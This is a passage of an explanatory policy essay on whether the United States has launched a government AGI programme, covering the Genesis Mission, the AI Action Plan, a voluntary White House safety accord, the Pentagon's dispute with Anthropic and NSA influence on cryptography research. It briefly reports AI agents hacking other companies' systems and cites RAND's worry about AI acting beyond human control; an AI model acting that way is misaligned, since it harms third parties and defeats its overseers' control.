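The commission usually claims to apply a stricter standard of evidence. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview about a later annual report, commissioner Leland Miller said that the staff often tell commissioners when the evidence does not support a point, and he called the published result "evidence-based". If Lovely's count is right, the commission did not publish evidence that met that standard for its most prominent recommendation of 2024.

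### What happened to the proposal

In February 2025 Congress was busy with a budget bill, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later. Congress has not created the programme. Its defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including AGI, but the committee's role is to study and plan.

The commission's next annual report made 28 recommendations. None of those in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) calls for an AGI programme, but one is classified, and the commissioners disclosed only that it concerns competition with China in advanced technology. The USCC's *Recommendations* page lists it second among the commission's ten key recommendations. It may include some form of the AGI proposal.

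The public recommendations on AI were mostly about chips and robots. The commissioners wanted technology to track exported chips, and they wanted Chinese customers to rent some advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them. They also proposed a task force on robots and other autonomous systems, led by the national security adviser. They recommended a new drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would run, as at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

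The commission's 2025 report described a race with China over quantum computing and called for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with that proposal. For this recommendation, the commissioners "presumed" that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break encryption and was probably hiding its most advanced work. Their AGI recommendation had also rested on an assumption about China, but they had not acknowledged it. They also set a date for the quantum programme and named its most important uses, which they had not done for AGI.

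In March 2026 the commission published a staff paper, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), whose description of Chinese policy fits poorly with a race to AGI. Luong repeated the commission's 2024 definition of AGI but explained that the similar Chinese term, "general AI", refers to broadly capable systems, which need not match human intelligence. She wrote that Chinese policy aims to raise productivity and fit models to particular industries. On her account, China expects to lead by spreading AI through its economy and improving it with use, without depending on a single breakthrough. She left open whether China prefers this approach or has adopted it because it lacks chips.

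A month later, Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, made a related argument to a House committee. He said the United States would have "the decisive advantage" if everything depended on computing power and the race to AGI, but he did not think Chinese policymakers were aiming for AGI.

By then the commission had turned to data. In April 2026 it held a hearing on China's data strategy (USCC, *Taking a Bigger Byte*, 2026). In August it published a report on how China collects industrial data that companies cannot gather from the internet and uses it to train AI. According to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, Kuiken told Reuters that a national data strategy was now the commission's most important recommendation.

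Commissioners had also visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in July, the commission's first trip to China in seven years, according to the USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026). They may have learned little about Chinese plans for AGI, since Kuiken complained that they could not get many of the meetings they wanted.

The USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November, with one chapter on data and another on China's efforts to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), describes several of the report's 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI programme. The commissioners wanted independent security checks before anyone used Chinese open-weight models, whose weights are free to download, in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. They also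 wanted companies that sell advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Like the DX rating, this would give American needs priority for scarce chips, but it would help American buyers in general and would not require a government project.

Two days later, the chairs of two House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They wanted the United States to build a competitive alternative, but the historical comparison they drew was with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The chairs feared that American businesses would come to depend on Chinese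 AI too. Reaching AGI first would not by itself prevent that, because many businesses choose Chinese models for their price.

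## Has the United States started such a project?

By December 2026 the United States had not started a Manhattan Project for AI in the main sense of a large government-led programme to build AGI before its rivals. President Trump and his energy secretary, Chris Wright, have compared their AI policies to the Manhattan Project, but the Energy Department's national programme, the Genesis Mission, applies AI to scientific problems. The companies that build the most capable models remain private and compete with one another.

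| Feature | Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | About $2 billion (about $30 billion today) | A $293 million funding call for the Genesis Mission; companies pay for the leading models themselves |
| Central command | One general in charge | The energy secretary, the White House science adviser and a separate AI task force; none of them runs the companies |
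| Merged laboratories | Scientists from many institutions gathered at government sites | Rival companies, each working with the government separately |
| Secrecy | Most employees knew only their own task | Open competitions for grants; companies sell their models to the public |
| Stated goal | An atomic bomb | "Dominance" in AI and faster science; neither the AI Action Plan nor the Genesis order mentions AGI |

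The Manhattan Project was itself secret, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that no AGI project exists. But an AGI project would be harder to hide. It would need many advanced chips, most of them made in Taiwan, data centres large enough to see in satellite photographs, and some of the few hundred people who lead the field. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov suspected that the Americans were working on a bomb because their leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. If the best-known AI researchers all went quiet, people would notice at least as quickly.

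### "Manhattan Project 2"

Wright used the phrase on 28 February 2025 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which grew out of the wartime project. *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, a report by Nashville's public radio station WPLN, quotes him as adding that it was critical for the United States to win "this race". His main announcement that day was that the Energy Department would promote nuclear power at Oak Ridge, mostly to supply electricity for AI.

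Wright also visited scientists at a "1,000 Scientists AI Jam Session", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. Staff from nine national laboratories spent the day with OpenAI and Anthropic, trying out commercial AI models on research problems. At Oak Ridge in 2025, the government's scientists were testing and helping to improve technology that companies had designed, whereas in the 1940s they had designed the bomb themselves and hired companies to build the plants. In the laboratory's account, Wright's comparison is about urgency, and the account mentions no new agency, budget or plan to build a model.

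The department has also offered the companies land. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for private data centres and power plants. Three of the four once produced material for nuclear weapons. The largest sums are private. In January 2025, the day after he returned to office, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House as they announced Stargate, a plan for the companies to raise and invest up to $500 billion in American data centres.

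### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. In the foreword, Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national-security imperative. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan aims to speed up private innovation, build infrastructure and extend American leadership in AI policy and security.

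The plan's language about a race resembles that of the congressional commission, but its idea of winning is different. Its introduction predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the most economically and militarily. This ecosystem includes the companies, chips, data centres and customers that depend on one another. A country could win such a race by selling ordinary AI products around the world, without building AGI.

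Most of the plan consists of instructions to government departments. The copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, is labelled as applying primarily to the government. Officials were to speed up permits for data centres, help export American AI to allies and remove rules that slow AI companies down. They were also to encourage companies to release open-weight models. Rival states can download these models too, so this policy is close to the opposite of wartime secrecy.

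One of the plan's proposals resembles the commission's DX rating. The Pentagon was to seek agreements with cloud companies that would give it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. The commission wanted that priority at once, but under the plan the companies could sell their computing power to other customers until an emergency arose.

### The Genesis Mission

Four months later, on 24 November 2025, Trump put the comparison in an executive order. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order describes a race for global dominance in AI but never mentions AGI. It defines the mission as a national effort to apply AI to scientific discovery.

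The Energy Department must build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific data. Scientists would use it to train foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) for particular fields, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of their research. In a materials laboratory, for instance, a model might propose an alloy, a robot would make and test it, and the model would use the result to choose the next one. The priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors.

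This overlaps somewhat with the pursuit of AGI. The order promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and an AI system that could do any scientist's work would be close to AGI. But a model can design alloys without being able to do most cognitive work. The order also does not single out AI research for automation, although Aschenbrenner's forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on that step.

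Authority over the Genesis Mission is divided. The energy secretary carries it out within his department, while the president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through a council. The secretary may appoint someone to run daily operations. Groves, by contrast, could choose sites, hire contractors and decide which scientists learned what. Nobody in charge of Genesis has comparable power over the AI companies, which take part through agreements. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, signed up individually and remained competitors.

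The order also allows much more openness than Groves did. It requires the department to vet users and follow the rules on classified information, but it also calls for officials to look for opportunities to work with foreign scientists. The department must settle who owns inventions from the mission and how partners may sell them.

#### Money

Scientific American pointed out that Trump's order did not set a budget and came amid massive cuts to federal research grants. Many of the order's instructions are "subject to available appropriations", meaning they depend on money from Congress. The Energy Department later announced a $293 million funding call for the mission, about 1% of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money. AI capital spending would reach $293 million in less than four hours at the rate Goldman Sachs models for 2026.

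The mission costs more than the funding call, because Genesis also uses the staff and computers of the national laboratories. In October 2025 the department announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle to install a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The machine would be very large for public science, but it would have only about 1% of the world's AI computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the total, and scientists in many fields would share it.

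Some of the money for Genesis may have come from existing science funds. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, disputes reports that his office has diverted research funds to the project (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports are right, the sums announced for Genesis overstate how much new money the government has added.

#### Results by late 2026

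The department received more than 5,000 proposals, which Gil called the largest response in its history, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). It announced the first large group of winners on 22 July 2026. In October it added 18 more, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). If the whole $293 million went to these projects, they would average just under $1 million each.

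That average suggests a broad research programme more than a crash effort to build one thing. Pennsylvania State University leads three of the projects and is a partner in another, Prometheus, according to the university's *Penn State scientists to lead three Genesis Mission projects*. Idaho National Laboratory runs Prometheus, which aims to speed up the development of nuclear energy.

The numbers of proposals and awards show interest in the programme but are little evidence of its scientific value. As of early December, most of the projects had been selected less than five months earlier. The order gave the department 270 days, or until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. It also requires a yearly report to the president on measurable scientific advances, with the first due in November 2026.

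The Department of Energy's launch statement sets a long-term target of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. It will be hard to tell whether the country has met the target, because researchers can publish twice as many papers without making twice as many important discoveries. The Manhattan Project's success was easier to judge because its goal was a working bomb.

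The government's new vocabulary makes Genesis sound closer to an AGI project than it is. Since Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on terminology, official announcements have used "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The October awards were therefore described as advancing "Super Intelligence for science", although the programme's purpose had not changed.

### Trump's case against slowing down

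On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins".

He acknowledged that "we can put guardrails" on AI but gave no details, and he accused unnamed "negative forces" of warning about things that "won't happen". He argued that winning would help with the risks. When a reporter later asked whether he was playing down the risks, he denied it and said that AI would do far more good than harm. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) writes that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

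Trump talks about the race much as the commission did, but he has not adopted its main proposal, probably in part because he thinks the United States is already winning. In 1942 no company was going to build an atomic bomb on its own, because the government was the only customer. AI companies have many customers and are spending heavily on their own, so a president who wants to keep a lead can stay out of their way. Trump has also let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, whereas Groves tried to buy up the world's known uranium to keep it from others.

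Leaving the companies alone is politically risky. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken from 17 to 20 September, in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also wanted to keep the lead over China, but he called for "some guardrails" and one big meeting with the industry's leaders.

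### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

At a White House meeting on 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the data centres that AI depends on, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four commitments. The companies would monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and use. They would watch for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and make sure models did not hack into systems on their own. An internal team would check these controls, an outside auditor would check them again, and independent board members would oversee the process.

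The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report:

| Commitment | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce how they will introduce them | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
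| Internal checks | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside audit | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

These deadlines are for setting up oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December audit deadline by signing a contract, even if its auditor had not yet examined any models.

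The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Publicly traded companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and a regulator inspects the auditors. The accord has neither safeguard, though it leaves open turning its measures into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

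The task force is the closest thing the government has to a central command for AI. Officially called the Super Intelligence Force, it adopted its charter in October, as reported in Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which suggests that the White House regards AI as a security matter. But at its December meeting, the group dealt with how companies would check their own models. It did not tell them what to build or ask them to pool their research. In September, Trump also said that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

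The companies did agree to meet regularly to set shared safety standards. But each company keeps its own models and the final say over them, unlike in the joint venture that Aschenbrenner predicted. The agreement could still make a later government project easier, because officials would already know whom to deal with and auditors would have some experience with the models.

### Talk of nationalisation

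The idea that the government might go further and take over the laboratories gained attention during 2026. AI executives discussed it publicly in the spring, and in June David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, raised it as a warning to the laboratories. Basu reported that by the end of September Sacks was praising the companies for "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Such warnings can influence companies even if nobody intends a takeover, because a company that fears one has more reason to accept voluntary rules.

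A president probably could not nationalise an AI company without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed in 1916, which allowed it in wartime.

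The government would also have to pay the owners. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock-market listing set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. At those prices, buying both companies would cost more than 100 times the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost. Their staff could still resign after the purchase.

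Part-ownership is cheaper. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI laboratory would give the public a share of the profits but little control over what the laboratory built. The administration also has political reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies' owners. MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump, received some of its biggest personal donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million.

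In October 2026 the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalisation from the left, basing his case on public control of the technology rather than a race with China. The commission, by contrast, had put speed first. A government that took over the laboratories for Ackerman's reason would not need to finish first and could use its control to slow their work.

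## How has the defence establishment responded?

The American defence establishment has mostly bought AI that companies already sell. It has begun to prepare for AGI, chiefly through a study committee that Congress ordered. There is no public evidence that it is building AGI, which would mean the government paying for or directing its training. People often confuse buying, preparing and building because the same few companies are involved in all three. An army can buy a chatbot for its clerks without assuming anything about what later models will do, and officials can prepare for AGI, as they do for earthquakes, without wanting it.

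### Buying today's AI

On 24 October 2024, less than four weeks before the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project, President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI known as NSM-25. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the government's "first-ever strategy" for harnessing AI and managing its risks (Shaw, *The National Security Memo on AI*, 2025). In the memorandum, Biden acknowledged that the recent leap in AI had happened "mostly outside of Government" (White House, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He wanted the United States to lead the development of safe AI, use it for national security with safeguards, and work with allies on international rules.

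Most of Biden's instructions helped companies or set out how agencies should use their products. Officials were to bring in skilled foreigners, simplify permits for data centres and look for ways that rivals might sabotage the AI supply chain. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would run voluntary tests of frontier models, the most capable of the day, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The instruction closest to building AGI required the Energy Department only to run a pilot project evaluating the use of linked AI systems and data sources for training at the scale of the leading models.

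Donald Trump cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office but left Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, in force for more than 16 months. He replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), said NSM-25 had imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. Trump told agencies to make the most advanced commercial models widely available to national-security staff "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. His stated aim was a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary, but the new memorandum does not mention AGI.

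Observers disagreed about whether Trump had tightened or loosened control over AI. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Michael Klare saw a more cautious, custodial approach in Trump's national security memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week. The Electronic Privacy Information Center took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum's text partly supports both views, because Trump tightened the government's control over its suppliers but cancelled limits on its own agencies. The guidance he rescinded included a framework that forbade agencies to remove humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rescinding it did not authorise agencies to remove them, and Trump gave officials 90 days to write new rules.

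The Pentagon had already been buying from the leading laboratories. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to speed up military adoption of AI. OpenAI's award had come a month earlier, and the companies would receive the full amount only if the Pentagon exercised all its options (Breaking Defense, 2025). Even the full $800 million would be less than 3% of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money. It would pay for adapting and using models, while the companies raised the money for training from other sources.

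In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy to senior leaders and commanders under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Defense Department.) By May the Pentagon was calling its goal an "AI-first fighting force", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). At the end of August it added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to an internal portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The portal then had products from three of the four companies that won contracts in 2025, while the fourth, Anthropic, was fighting the Pentagon in court.

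### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still banned them from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept similar wording. Amodei refused on 26 February. This chronology comes from the later appeals court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

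The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use a tool. In a public statement on the day he refused, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of a person's life.

Amodei wrote that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, to force the company to remove its limits. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

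On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth relied partly on a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, which Congress passed after a scare about Russian antivirus software. Trump had also told other federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

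Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used separate legal designations. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026).

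Four weeks later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in the continued use of Claude. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

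On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November Samuel Morse still expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse, 2026). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

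A contract worth at most $200 million gave the Pentagon little leverage over a company of Anthropic's size. The label put more pressure on Anthropic because it also affected its business with other defence contractors, but Anthropic did not change its terms. The Pentagon lost access to some of the best models available, though it could replace them with those of Anthropic's competitors. A government could not replace a reluctant laboratory so easily if it needed every leading one to join a crash programme. Aschenbrenner's prediction that the companies would join a national project more or less willingly therefore looks less likely to come true than it did in 2024.

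Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or substantially change an AI system that national-security staff depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end their contracts with companies that repeatedly go against the memorandum's policies, although officials can grant waivers of up to a year. These rules give the government more control over the copy of a model that it uses, but not over what a company trains next.

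### Preparing for AGI

The clearest official preparation for AGI came from Congress. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (U.S. Congress, 2025). House and Senate negotiators put a version into the annual defence bill, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported. The defence bill became law on 18 December 2025, with the committee given a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

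The law gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) makes the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff its co-chairs. The second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force also sit on it. These members have real influence over budgets and plans, but few are likely to be AI specialists.

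The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from today's models to chips that imitate the brain. It must plan how the armed forces would adopt such systems while keeping humans able to override them, and how to defend against an enemy that had them. It must also assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by adversaries. Congress therefore asked the Pentagon to find out whether rivals were racing to build AGI, which the congressional commission had assumed. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Hegseth about the committee's importance to competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

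Congress did not give the committee the power to build a model or the money to train one. Its first public findings are due by 31 January 2027, and the law that created it expires at the end of that year. If AGI arrives in 2027, as Aschenbrenner thinks it could, the committee would close just as its work became urgent.

Some of the Pentagon's other preparations would be useful whether or not AGI arrives soon. According to Lawfare, the same defence law requires the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Trump's June memorandum also offers to help companies vet their staff and secure their data centres, and it orders a plan for high-security government computing facilities. These could one day house a government AGI project, but their stated purpose is to give national-security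 agencies enough computing power to use AI.

Staffing has lagged behind these plans. Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That same month, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its own limits. The argument that the government can be trusted to police its use of AI is weaker if most of the oversight posts are empty.

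#### RAND's five problems

The most careful case for preparing without a crash programme came from RAND in February 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon strategist, and Joel Predd, who also worked on RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, set out five ways in which AGI could endanger the United States:

| Problem | How it could arise |
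|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | The first country with AGI gains a sudden and decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves its rival unable to strike back in kind |
| Systemic shifts in power | AGI changes economies and armies more gradually, and the countries that adopt it best gain the most |
| Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction | AGI guides people with little training through the steps of making a pathogen or destructive malware |
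| Artificial entities with agency | AI systems act on their own in ways that people can't predict or stop |
| Instability | States race, misjudge one another and perhaps go to war, even if nobody ever builds AGI |

Mitre and Predd warn that a policy aimed at one of these problems can make another worse. A Manhattan Project, for instance, mainly addresses the fear of wonder weapons. It could increase instability by convincing China's leaders that they were about to lose everything, and researchers in a hurry might build a system they could not control. Releasing open-weight models could help American technology spread abroad, which matters if power shifts gradually, but it would also give those models to people who want to make a pathogen.

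Mitre and Predd also explain why comparing AGI with the atomic bomb can mislead. After German scientists split the uranium atom in 1938, physicists could describe how a chain reaction might produce a bomb. Nobody has an equally clear account of how to build AGI or what it would do in a war. They therefore advise the government to prepare for several possible futures and to stay ready to move quickly if it sees a decisive first-mover advantage.

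This advice carries a risk that supporters of a race would stress. The United States could safely start its bomb project slowly only because Germany was making little progress. If AGI does produce a wonder weapon and China is close to building it, a government that waits for clearer evidence might wait too long. Mitre and Predd's approach makes more sense if officials can recognise the warning signs in time, which is one reason the Pentagon's unfinished work on forecasting matters.

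### Building AGI, and influence without ownership

The Pentagon has announced no project to train its own AGI. Trump's June memorandum lets agencies develop AI internally, but only where a commercial product would not be secure enough or would not suit the mission. An agency might, for example, train a small model on classified satellite images, which would be far less capable than AGI.

The government can still influence what private laboratories work on. On 3 December 2026 the New York Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The NSA wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

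VandeHei (2026) gave a similar account for Axios in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He reported that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the laboratories to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

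Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

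The NSA then disputed the reports of a request and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). An agency could ask for a pause in one narrow field and still deny slowing AI in general, so the denial does not settle what happened. The companies' own statement is firmer evidence, and it shows that the government had a say in what two private laboratories published and when.

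There is a precedent in cryptography. In the late 1970s the NSA worried about academic research in the field, and in 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, which some did. By contrast, General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could order his scientists to keep quiet.

Influence that depends on companies' cooperation has limits. The government learned about the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them, and the companies seem to have kept the final decision on whether to continue. It is also easier to persuade a laboratory to keep one discovery quiet than to make it hand over its researchers and computing power. The episode is therefore good evidence that the government can restrain some AI research without nationalising companies, but weak evidence that it could direct a race to AGI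 in the same way.

VandeHei goes further, claiming that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government already has more power over AI companies than the voluntary Accord suggests. His article does not identify the models or the legal authority officials used.

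The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was consulting Anthropic about some of the country's most sensitive secrets while the department's lawyers defended the decision to treat the company's products as a security risk. These positions can be consistent, because the Pentagon may find a company's warnings useful without wanting to depend on its models in a war. But they suggest that the defence establishment does not have a single plan for AGI.

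### Officials for and against a crash programme

Several people who have worked in government favour a crash programme. Randall Schriver, an assistant secretary of defence in Trump's first term, was one of the commissioners behind the 2024 recommendation. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, later became under secretary of state for economic affairs. Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project had worked at the Pentagon and then as chief of staff to Trump's national security adviser H. R. McMaster.

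The opponents have similar experience. Eric Schmidt had chaired the Pentagon's board of outside advisers on innovation before he warned against a Manhattan Project. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities under Biden, raised a different objection with Lauren Kahn in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025). They argued that pursuing superintelligence distracts the United States from adopting the AI it already has, and that the country could fall behind China in practical uses while waiting for a breakthrough that might not come soon.

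Trump's current officials have generally preferred to rely on the companies. At the signing of the Accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). That preference leaves open whether the officials would support a crash programme if the companies fell behind.

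Horowitz and Kahn's objection would be much weaker if AGI were close and gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, because a few years of better logistics software would then matter little. If the benefits arrive gradually, the army that learns to use ordinary AI well has the better strategy, even if another country reaches AGI first.

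## Is China racing to build AGI first?

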